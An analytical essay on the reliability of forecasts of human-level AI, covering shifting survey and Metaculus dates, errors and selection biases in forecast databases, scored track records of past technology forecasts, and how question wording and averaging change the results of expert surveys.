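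A forecaster can reasonably keep predicting that AI is the same number of years away. Suppose someone thinks that AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, which puts their median twenty years away. If AI hasn't arrived a year later, they have no reason to change the 3.4%, so their median is still twenty years away. AI Impacts makes this general point in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, where it also found that forecasts from before and after 2000 looked ahead by similar amounts. But all six forecasts from before 1980 looked ahead less than the overall median of thirty years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

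In forecasts made since the study, the predicted distance to AI has changed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a 2016 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at all tasks within 45 years. The table compares this with two later surveys, using figures from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. It also includes forecasts of general AI from the public forecasting site Metaculus, taken from *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025).

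| Forecasters | Asked in | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| AI researchers | 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| Metaculus | January 2022 | 2055 | 33 |
| Metaculus | June 2025 | 2033 | 8 |

The researchers' median got 21 years closer in seven years. By 2023 it had moved from well outside the range that Armstrong and Sotala found suspicious to inside it. The Metaculus median went past that range. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found the same movement towards earlier dates in surveys, prediction markets and models that extrapolate from computing power.

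The leaders of AI companies have given even shorter forecasts, of two to five years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. They may have other motives, such as raising money, but a date that close gives them little protection from being proved wrong. The only remaining support for the claim is that about a third of the published forecasts collected by 2012 put AI roughly twenty years away, and nobody has established why.

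### Whose forecasts are on record?

The cluster could also reflect whose forecasts the searchers found. AI Impacts cut the list from 95 forecasts to 65, mainly by removing survey results, duplicates and repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years. Muehlhauser then looked at who had made the remaining 65, and found that about 70% came from three small circles:

- Five were by the first AI scientists, before 1971.
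- Eighteen were by a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, many of them on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat.
- Twenty-three came from people whom Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist, interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

Kruel's interviewees were varied, and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and a historian, but Kruel chose them all and asked them much the same questions. The searchers also had links to two of the three circles. They worked for MIRI, which had created the website where most of Kruel's interviews appeared, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the 1990s futurists, had co-founded MIRI. Muehlhauser thinks that searchers from another network, such as machine learning researchers, might have found a fairly different set of forecasts.

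People who publish a date for AI are also unrepresentative. AI Impacts argues in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* that people who expect AI within ten years have a more urgent and surprising message than those who expect it in a hundred, so they are more likely to write about it and find a publisher. The choice of topic can have the same effect. If ten people write books about 2050, those who expect AI by then will mention it, and the others may have no reason to.

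The way researchers record forecasts can add to the problem. Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The original database included Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but left out Kapor's, because Kapor didn't predict when a computer would pass. People who thought AI was impossible are missing for the same reason. Armstrong noted that this view was common in the early days of computing, and that the database has no forecasts from before the 1990s that put AI more than fifty years away.

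AI Impacts estimated the size of these effects by comparing published forecasts with survey answers from similar groups of people. The surveys gave later dates, but the difference was, very roughly, less than a decade. That is a reason to move a published date a few years later, but not to ignore it.

Surveys also have a selection problem, because people choose whether to answer. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, noted that people working specifically on AGI were the most eager to answer Müller and Bostrom's survey. Only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the hundred most cited authors in AI.

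Walsh also described a survey in which Oren Etzioni asked fellows of AAAI, a leading AI society, when superintelligence would arrive. Only 7.5% chose "10–25 years", while 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. These answers show little sign of a preference for twenty years, although superintelligence is a higher bar than human-level AI.

### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala found that their 62 expert and 33 non-expert forecasts had almost identical distributions, and concluded that expertise added nothing. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the finding in 2014. Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the finding had no basis.

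Grace noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. The closest was a column for how each person had arrived at their forecast, with entries such as "outside view", "causal model" and "expert authority". Exactly 62 forecasts had the entry "expert authority", which left 33 others. Sotala suggested that he and Armstrong must have mistaken this column for a list of experts, and both accepted the correction.

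"Expert authority" seems to have meant that a forecast relied on an expert's judgement without giving further reasons. An AI researcher who explained their reasoning could count as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on researchers' opinions could count as an expert. Brad Darrach, the journalist whose *Life* article misquoted Minsky, was classed as an "expert", and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter as a "non-expert". At least five people, including Kurzweil and Good, were in both groups.

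Grace saw only about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group, so the column did partly reflect expertise. Her correction means that the study never properly compared experts with laypeople, but it doesn't prove that they disagree.

AI Impacts had sorted the forecasters by their actual work, and Armstrong used these groups to redo the analysis for Grace's post. He used a range of 10 to 25 years, wider than the original, so the shares are not directly comparable with the earlier figures.

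| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different. Armstrong still saw a tendency to favour 10 to 25 years in every group except "others", but he called the data "incredibly sparse". The 13% in the last group could be one forecast out of eight.

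In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, AI Impacts lists several possible reasons why AGI researchers forecast earlier dates than other AI researchers. AGI researchers may underestimate how long their own projects will take. They may know something that others don't. Or they may have entered the field because they already expected AGI soon, in which case their forecasts partly reflect who chose to join. In *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, AI Impacts judged that this last effect probably makes published forecasts too early, perhaps by decades.

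That conclusion now looks less certain. Among forecasts made since 2000, the median was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. By June 2025, the Metaculus median was also 2033. The definitions differ and 2033 hasn't arrived, but forecasters who chose their field because they expected AGI soon may still be right.

The 2012 study also contained a subtler mistake. Armstrong and Sotala found that 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed had looked about as far ahead as the full set. They inferred that newer forecasts probably had the same flaws as the failed ones. AI Impacts objected that short-range forecasts fail first, so they should be overrepresented among failed forecasts.

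Suppose thirty people make forecasts in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, and each time ten people predict AI in ten years, ten in twenty and ten in thirty. If AI hasn't arrived by 2005, thirty of the ninety forecasts have failed. Twenty of those are ten-year forecasts, ten are twenty-year and none are thirty-year. The failed forecasts are shorter on average than the full set, even though people's forecasting habits never changed. In the study, the two sets looked alike, which suggests that habits did change.

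Armstrong and Sotala's study contained two errors, and both made AI experts look worse than the data justified. The first went uncorrected for four years, and Grace could find it because Armstrong and Sotala had published their spreadsheet.

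## What do forecasts of other technologies show?

Most forecasts of human-level AI can't be scored yet, but many forecasts of other technologies, such as aeroplanes, nuclear power and pocket telephones, can be, because their dates have passed. Sceptics about AI cite fusion power, which physicists since the 1950s have expected within a few decades, while people who expect AI soon cite the experts who dismissed flight and nuclear energy shortly before they arrived. These stories are mostly true, though several of the famous quotations are less reliable than they look, and stories can't show how often forecasters are wrong. Researchers who scored whole collections of forecasts mostly found hit rates between a third and three quarters, and much of that spread comes from differences in what they counted as a hit.

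### Flight

In 1901 Wilbur Wright predicted that people would fly some day, but that "it would not be within our lifetime", according to his own account, quoted on a Mississippi State University website. He and his brother Orville had gone home discouraged from a season of glider tests at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. They had broken the distance record, and Octave Chanute, an engineer who advised them, assured them that nobody had ever had better results, but Wilbur considered the tests a failure. The brothers made the first powered flights in December 1903.

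The prediction exists in several versions. In a speech in Paris in November 1908, which Aviation Quotations reprints, Wilbur recalled telling Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years, and Time magazine repeated that version as fact. The thousand-year figure is doubtful, and even Wilbur's two versions are recollections. But in both of them he expected flight to take far longer than it did, even though he was building the machine himself.

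Wilbur also told his Paris audience that the mistake had shocked him so much that he had refrained from all prediction ever since. He hadn't. Wright, in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter from January of the same year, was still insisting that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. He made fun of three rivals in France who had predicted, two years earlier, that someone there would surpass the Wrights within three months. The three rivals were too fast, but Wilbur was probably too slow again, since Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel in July 1909. (Wilbur could have replied that Blériot's success was not independent, because European builders knew something of the Wrights' methods.)

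The best-known newspaper prediction is also weaker evidence than it seems. In October 1903, Samuel Langley's flying machine, funded by the War Department and the Smithsonian Institution, crashed into the Potomac River. A *New York Times* editorial then suggested that building a machine that really flew might take between one million and ten million years. The Wrights flew about ten weeks later. The editorial's writer got the figure from a mocking comparison with the time birds took to evolve wings, and might have given a very different answer if asked for a serious date. Popular accounts such as Commonplace Fun Facts' *How Did the Wright Brothers Defy A Million-Year Failed Prediction?* (2022) nevertheless treat the figure as a failed forecast.

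There is better evidence that many people doubted flight was possible. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *A Legacy of Greatness* quotes *The Washington Post* as declaring in 1897, "It is a fact that man can't fly." Orville Wright later said that scarcely anyone believed in flight until they had seen it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and His Great White Bird*.

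### Nuclear energy

According to a newspaper report, Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in September 1933 that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". He was reportedly discussing experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms, and he called this a very inefficient way to produce energy. He was right about that method but wrong to dismiss atomic power in general.

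The report annoyed Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London. By his own later account, he soon saw that neutrons might succeed where protons failed, because a neutron has no electric charge and so a nucleus doesn't repel it. If an element released two neutrons each time it absorbed one, one reaction would cause two more, those two would cause four, and so on. Szilard applied for a patent on this chain reaction in 1934, but he didn't know which element would work. Chemists in Berlin found at the end of 1938 that uranium nuclei split. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech.

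Once reactors existed, many people forecast faster progress than occurred. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that the next generation could expect electricity "too cheap to meter", which didn't happen. Strauss didn't specify a type of reactor. Some writers think he meant fusion, which releases energy by joining light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones, though people often quote the line as the nuclear industry's promise about its first power stations.

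The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted in 1955 that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky recounts that the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke imagined in 1960 that huge factories would use cheap fusion power to extract metals from the sea, perhaps before the end of the century. No power station was running on fusion in 1975 or in 2000. Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, published by Open Philanthropy in 2019, mentions a correct but rarely repeated old forecast that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000.

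### Solar power and energy demand

Flight and fission each arrived in a few dramatic steps. Solar power grew gradually, so its forecasters could check their numbers every year. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar panels. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, projected about 240 gigawatts by 2030, and the world passed that level in 2016. The agency presents such figures as the result of existing policies and not as forecasts, which excuses part of the error. However, it kept making the same mistake for years, repeatedly projecting that annual installations would level off, which suggests a bias. (It isn't a bias about all clean energy, since green hydrogen and carbon capture grew more slowly than many forecasters expected.)

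Solar forecasters wrongly assumed that growth would slow down, but an official American forecast of energy use made the opposite mistake. In 1972 the Department of the Interior assumed that the country's energy use would keep growing by 3.6% a year, as it had for two decades. According to Berkeley Lab researchers, this gave a forecast of 201 exajoules for the year 2000. Americans used a little over half that amount. The trend ended soon after the forecast, when the oil embargo of 1973 raised prices.

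### Scoring whole collections

A book of famous bad predictions would look much the same whether experts were wrong 5% of the time or 95%. People repeat a failed forecast if the forecaster was eminent and the invention important, and they forget the dull forecasts that came true. To estimate an error rate, researchers have to choose a set of forecasts before knowing how they turned out, and then score all of them.

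One such collection is *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) had a panel judge the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checked forecasts from 16 documents by bodies such as NASA and the United Nations, most of them from the 1960s to the 1980s. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) used forecasts of land warfare made in the 1990s. For *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (2022), Leech and others at Arb Research, a research consultancy, scored predictions in the non-fiction of Clarke and two other science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein.

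| Forecasts | Number scored | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Year 2000* | 100 | Average rating of "okay" or better from eight judges | About 45% |
| NASA, UN and others | 435 | Event happened close to the predicted date | 35% |
| Military technology for 2020 | 81 | A tested system, a product or an experimental use existed | 76% |
| Asimov | 52 | Scorers judged it correct | 44% |
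| Clarke | 277 | Scorers judged it correct | 47% |
| Heinlein | 60 | Scorers judged it correct | 32% |

The military figure is an average of scores that allowed partial credit. The figures for the three writers cover predictions made at least thirty years ahead and leave out those the scorers found ambiguous.

#### The Year 2000

Albright's judges gave some of their best ratings to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and widespread use of computers in business. Forecasts of human hibernation for months or years and of mining with nuclear explosives got some of the worst. Andy Hines, who teaches forecasting at the University of Houston, later graded the same list. He had expected to find a higher hit rate than the panel did, but he counted only 49% as clear hits and another 25% as close.

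Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than that. They wrote that a responsible person could argue that each innovation was very likely before 2000, and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) considered whether this meant they expected 90–95% to come true, since many of the items were radical and they also denied trying to predict the future. A second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, suggests an answer. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If they thought every item on the first list was more likely than that, they gave each a probability above 83%. Only 45% came true, so they were hugely overconfident.

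#### Forecasts with dates

Mullins counted a forecast as a hit if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1970 for 2000 looked 30 years ahead, so it would count as a hit if the event happened from 1991 to 2009. Of the 128 forecasts about technology, 47 (37%) were hits. Forecasts about the economy did worst, with about 18% hits.

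She calculated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time and concluded that every forecasting method beat guessing, but this doesn't follow for all of them. Her test could show only that a method was worse than guessing, and she treated a failure to show this as proof that the method was better. Forecasts drawn from expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time, less often than random guesses would, although the gap was small enough to be chance. Forecasts that extended measured trends succeeded 49% of the time.

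Mullins also concluded that long-range forecasts were as likely to predict events too early as too late, and Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) had reported the same balance in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. But Mullins could calculate an error in years only for the 236 forecasts whose events had happened, and not for another 187 in her main sample. If someone forecast a machine for 1990 and it still didn't exist in 2018, the forecast was too early but didn't count towards the average error. So the finding doesn't rule out a general tendency to expect new technology too soon.

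Among forecasts of events that did happen, experts predicted the events an average of six years too late. This is weak evidence that experts underestimate progress, because it rests on 19 forecasts, nearly all from one 1964 study by the research institute RAND. That study used the Delphi method, which the National Academies describe as giving experts a series of questionnaires, with feedback between rounds. Some of the experts' forecasts were for things that seemed to exist already. For example, they predicted that armies would have a lightweight personal rocket weapon by 1984, but soldiers were using the bazooka in 1942. Mullins suspected that her researchers had misunderstood what the experts meant.

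#### Military technology

Kott and Perconti worked for the US Army's research laboratory, and their ten judges were senior Army scientists. The judges counted a technology as achieved if someone, in any country, had tested a complete system, offered it for sale or used it experimentally. They didn't require armies to have widely adopted it, since that can depend on whether a war breaks out. One source was an adventure novel by an intelligence officer.

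This standard explains much of the high score. A technology that arrived fifteen years before the forecast date still counted as a hit, whereas Mullins would usually have marked it as a miss. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "It is possible, if research succeeds" became a plain statement that the technology would exist by 2020. This made the forecasts easier to score but hid how sure the forecasters had been.

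The biggest gap, as Kott and Perconti acknowledged, is that they scored only technologies that somebody had forecast. An important new weapon that none of the five sources had mentioned didn't lower the score. They considered such omissions just as serious as false alarms, because a country that fails to foresee a weapon may be surprised by an enemy that has it. The other collections have the same gap.

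#### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky commissioned the Arb study to answer critics who said that nobody can foresee the distant future. He chose the three writers because they were famous for entertaining stories, so their fame didn't depend on accurate predictions. The Arb team found 475 files of their non-fiction, about a third of what they had written, and searched them for predictions. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so the team usually assumed they looked as far ahead as the same author's dated predictions did on average.

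The team also rated how surprising each prediction would have been at the time. In 1964, Asimov correctly expected that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones, but he also expected vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Of the predictions the team rated difficult, Asimov got 10 out of 21 right, Clarke 14 out of 24 and Heinlein 1 out of 17. Many of Heinlein's correct predictions were easy, such as that there would be no time travel.

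Karnofsky called Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad, and concluded that the three records together looked "fine". He acknowledged that this was a judgement call, because there is no standard for how many such predictions a thoughtful person should get right. He also had a stake in the answer, since he was arguing that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history.

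### How much can anyone learn from the scores?

Muehlhauser doubted that anyone could learn much from past technology forecasts. He had studied earlier collections and commissioned Mullins's work, but he advised against drawing major conclusions from it, partly because her method treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. For example, someone forecast in 1978 that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The actual figure, 58.5%, seems close, but the forecast counted as a failure because the share had already reached 55% in 1985, just outside the allowed range of years.

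Many old forecasts are too vague to score reliably, whatever the method. The 1964 RAND study predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a program that plays excellent chess would count. Other forecasts are precise, but the facts needed to check them are hard to find. For example, two sources gave different figures for the number of Americans over the age of 14 in 2000.

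Most forecasters also failed to say how sure they were, which makes their hit rates hard to judge. If half of the predicted events happened, a forecaster who gave each a 50% chance did very well, but one who gave each a 90% chance was far too confident. Words such as "likely" are too vague to solve this. In 1961 American military chiefs told President Kennedy that an invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

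Scores also depend on how difficult the forecasts were. Anyone can score well by predicting that the world's population will stay above five billion. A simple way to measure difficulty would be to compare the forecasters with an informed member of the public or a straight line drawn through past data, but this is rarely possible with the collections. Muehlhauser also found that hardly anyone had planned to check the forecasts, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard. When one method beat another, the cause was unclear. For example, trend forecasters may have done better than experts because they answered easier questions.

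A forecaster's measured accuracy also depends on who does the grading. Hines reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil counted 78% of his own predictions as exactly right. Dan Luu, a programmer who compared several futurists, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%. They may have graded different predictions, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Karnofsky cites two other assessments, which found that the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009 were true about as often as false, and those for 2019 were false almost three times as often as true.

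Responding to these doubts, Karnofsky agrees that past forecasters were often overconfident, but argues that they may still have been able to make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true. Hit rates of 40–50% kept appearing in the collections he examined. If Kahn and Wiener had said "about half of these will happen", their list would have been well calibrated.

Comparisons between technologies within each collection are also more reliable than the overall hit rates. A strict judge lowers the score for every kind of technology, so the differences between them can remain. Three groups with different judges and different definitions of a hit found much the same pattern, with forecasts about computers and information technology generally more accurate than others. Albright's judges rated about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication as correct, against half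 or fewer in every other field. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 87% for technologies that gather or process information and 65% for those with physical effects, such as weapons and vehicles. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest.

Albright thought this was because computers had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable by 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend. His explanation is plausible and fits the success of trend forecasts in Mullins's sample, but Kott and Perconti called the reasons "far from obvious".

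There is also some evidence that accuracy declines slowly as forecasts extend further ahead. Among Mullins's forecasts, all made at least ten years ahead, those made more than twenty years ahead did as well as those made ten years ahead. Muehlhauser found little decline in Philip Tetlock's data on political and economic experts, which people often cite as showing that forecasts become worthless after five years. The experts' probabilities missed the actual frequencies by an average of about 15 percentage points over one or two years and 16 over longer periods, mostly three to five years. However, Fye and colleagues found success rates of 38–39% for technology forecasts of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones, according to Kott and Perconti.

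### What carries over to AI

The computing results are the most relevant to AI, and they are encouraging for forecasters who extend trends in computing power. Such trends can show when a certain amount of computing power will be available, but forecasters of human-level AI also have to guess how much a machine needs to match a human researcher. That makes their forecasts harder to make than most of those Albright's judges scored. Kahn and Wiener, for example, could expect businesses to use computers everywhere because businesses were already using them.

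Transformative AI poses a further difficulty because it is defined by its effects on society. Kott and Perconti's 76% is based on whether a device existed somewhere, and a working prototype of a capable AI would meet that standard long before the economy changed. Mullins's low score for economic forecasts suggests that the timing of large economic changes is harder to predict, although those forecasts were mostly about ordinary growth, not new technology.

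Karnofsky argues that modern AI forecasts deserve more trust than the three writers' predictions because much more effort goes into them. He adds that even a record like theirs would justify taking the possibility of transformative AI seriously. That seems a good reason not to dismiss the possibility, but a weaker basis for estimating its probability. The three writers were right on 25 of the 62 difficult predictions, or 40%, but this is an average across predictions about rockets, phones and medicine, and nobody knows whether human-level AI is more like the predictions they got right or the other 37.

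In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls that two years before Wilbur Wright flew, he thought flight was fifty years away, and that Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one himself. Yudkowsky argues that if even the inventors couldn't see how close they were, people outside the leading projects have little hope of predicting when AGI will arrive, and should not expect an obvious sign that it is near.

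Yudkowsky chose cases in which the technology arrived, so his examples can't show how often expert doubt is mistaken. He partly grants this, and notes that people also say "fifty years" when a technology really is far off. A few examples are enough to support his narrower claim, and Wilbur's is a good one. Bhabha's forecast shows that an insider can err as badly in the other direction.

Fermi's case is less clear. Szilard recalled that Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant that they might die of it. Fermi's estimate was not necessarily a bad forecast, even though the chain reaction worked.

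## How much do survey answers depend on the question?

AI Impacts has surveyed thousands of AI researchers, and journalists often report the results as the date by which experts expect machines to match people. But that date can move by decades when the wording of the question changes. In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047. When the question was about every job instead, their date for a 50% chance was 2116.

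### From three answers to a group forecast

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four rounds of the survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and the questions were almost identical each time, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 round was the largest. The answers are quick judgements. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) was expected to take about 15 minutes and asked for "current best guesses".

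The team asks about dates in two ways and randomly assigns each respondent to one. Under *fixed probabilities*, respondents write how many years it will take for a milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Under *fixed years*, they write how likely the milestone is within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI the last figure is 40 years because of a mistake in an early round, which the team kept for consistency. Some people found these questions hard. In 2023, 206 of 2,752 respondents gave at least one set of probabilities that fell as the number of years increased, which is impossible, so the team discarded those answers.

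The team fits a smooth curve, called a *gamma curve*, to each person's three answers. The group's 50% date is the year when the average of everyone's probabilities reaches 50%. If one person gives HLMI an 80% chance by 2040 and another gives it 10%, their joint forecast is 45%, which neither of them believes.

### One respondent, two framings

Suppose Maya, an AI researcher, takes the 2023 survey and gets the version with fixed probabilities, in which she fills in the years. She gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Suppose that in the version with fixed years, in which she fills in the probabilities, she would have answered 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40.

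These answers conflict. Drawing straight lines between the points in her first set shows roughly what she should have written in the second.

| Years from 2023 | Chance implied by her dates | Chance she gives directly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 23% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | About 77% | 50% |

Maya's dates imply a 50% chance of HLMI by 2043, and her probabilities imply a 50% chance by 2063. She is invented, but Adamczewski found that her answers to both versions were the median answers of real respondents. Each real respondent saw only one version, chosen at random, so the two groups should have held similar views.

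The averaged curves show a similar difference. Grace and colleagues found that the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 with fixed years. The published date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057. Fixed years also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and for other milestones. When asked about machines that could replace retail salespeople, the median respondent with fixed years gave a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of those with fixed probabilities named that year or an earlier one.

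Nobody knows which version gives better forecasts, so the team weights them equally. It's also unknown why the two versions get different answers. Perhaps asking when something will be 90% likely suggests that it will happen eventually, while asking for its chance within ten years makes it easy to answer "probably not".

The effect complicates comparisons with older surveys. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom asked only about fixed probabilities, and they would probably have got later dates if they had also asked about fixed years. Anyone who compares their dates with those from later surveys may mistake a change in the question for a change in opinion.

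### Every task or every occupation?

The gap between HLMI and full automation of labour (FAOL) is even larger: in all three rounds, Grace and colleagues found that the 50% date for FAOL was more than sixty years after the one for HLMI. Yet occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too. FAOL should therefore arrive at most slightly later than HLMI.

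| Round | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | FAOL, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

(The journal version of the 2023 results gives 2136 instead of 2138 for the 2016 round.) In 2023, the gap was ten years for the 10% dates, compared with 69 years for the 50% dates.

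The respondents weren't contradicting themselves, because the team asked some people about HLMI and others about FAOL, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains. But the wording differed in several ways that might matter. The team told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. It asked the FAOL group first about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. (The most common type of answer was a job in computing or mathematics, the respondents' own field.)

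Respondents may also have misread the question about occupations and thought about adoption, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. Even specialists can make this mistake, as Sarma and colleagues did in a 2026 review of AI forecasts when they described the FAOL estimate as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability.

A third way of asking gives a date much closer to the one for HLMI. The team asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If someone has worked in an area for five years and thinks it has covered a fifth of the distance in that time, the area would need another 20 years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This makes the FAOL date look like an outlier, but the comparison is imperfect. The projection is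 for a typical area of AI, and the slowest area would take longer. On the other hand, the projection assumes a constant pace, while 60% of respondents said progress in their area had sped up.

The HLMI date also moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, after barely moving since 2016. The questions stayed the same, so rewording can't explain the change. The team invited authors from six conferences and journals instead of two, but respondents from the original two gave much the same answers as the rest. Researchers had probably changed their minds after a year that included the release of ChatGPT. However, they revised their views about the next decade much less than their views about the distant future. Their forecasts for 32 narrower tasks moved earlier by an average of only one year, and 11 of those forecasts moved later.

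### Curves, averages and headlines

A gamma curve can match any two points exactly but usually not three. Adamczewski found some of the fits were very poor. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. The fitting method counted this as a small error because the two percentages are close, even though the curve had turned odds of nine to one into thousands to one.

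Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points. This hardly changed the group forecast, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable.

The choice between mean and median matters much more. Suppose five people give FAOL chances of 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90% by some year. The mean is about 32%, but the median is 5%. In the real answers for 2040 and 2060, most respondents likewise gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones. For distant years the pattern reverses, and a few doubters pull the mean below the median. Using the median instead of the mean therefore makes automation look less likely in the earlier years and more likely in the later ones.

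Other kinds of average work badly with these data. The team counted an answer of "never" as 100 million years, so the mean wait for a 90% chance of HLMI is about 457,000 years, while the median is 50 years. Averaging the odds instead of the probabilities would give more weight to the difference between 1% and 0.1%, but a single answer of 0% could make the group's forecast zero.

The table compares the published methods with Adamczewski's preferred version, which uses the median and combines the answers about HLMI and FAOL with equal weight.

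| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, published method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, published method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's recalculation puts the 50% date for FAOL at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116. He has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, and chose it mainly for a convenient mathematical property. He is more confident about combining the two questions, because readers otherwise tend to hear about only one of them. He checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. Six of these gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The press can be just as selective, as in VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*.

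Adamczewski's complaint about selective reporting is fair, but no respondent answered a combined question, and the combined date of 2073 depends on giving the two sets of answers equal weight. He replies that the published dates already combine answers to fixed-year and fixed-probability questions. They do, but those questions plainly ask about the same event, whereas respondents may have understood HLMI and FAOL as different events. It seems safer to report both dates. Adamczewski also advises giving two points on the curve, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, which avoids the problem of a single headline year.

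### A share of votes reported as a chance

A forecast's meaning can also change between the questionnaire and the report. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts it surveys repeatedly about AI. The survey described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. In the rapid one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

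Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the experts had answered a different question. The institute had asked them what percentage of panellists, at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

Suppose Anna is certain that the panel will split, with 28% choosing slow, 49% moderate and 23% rapid. Ben thinks the result will be so clear that everyone will agree, and he gives a 23% chance that they will all choose rapid. Both write 23% for the rapid scenario, but Anna is certain that it won't be the panel's most popular choice, while Ben thinks there is a 23% chance that it will be.

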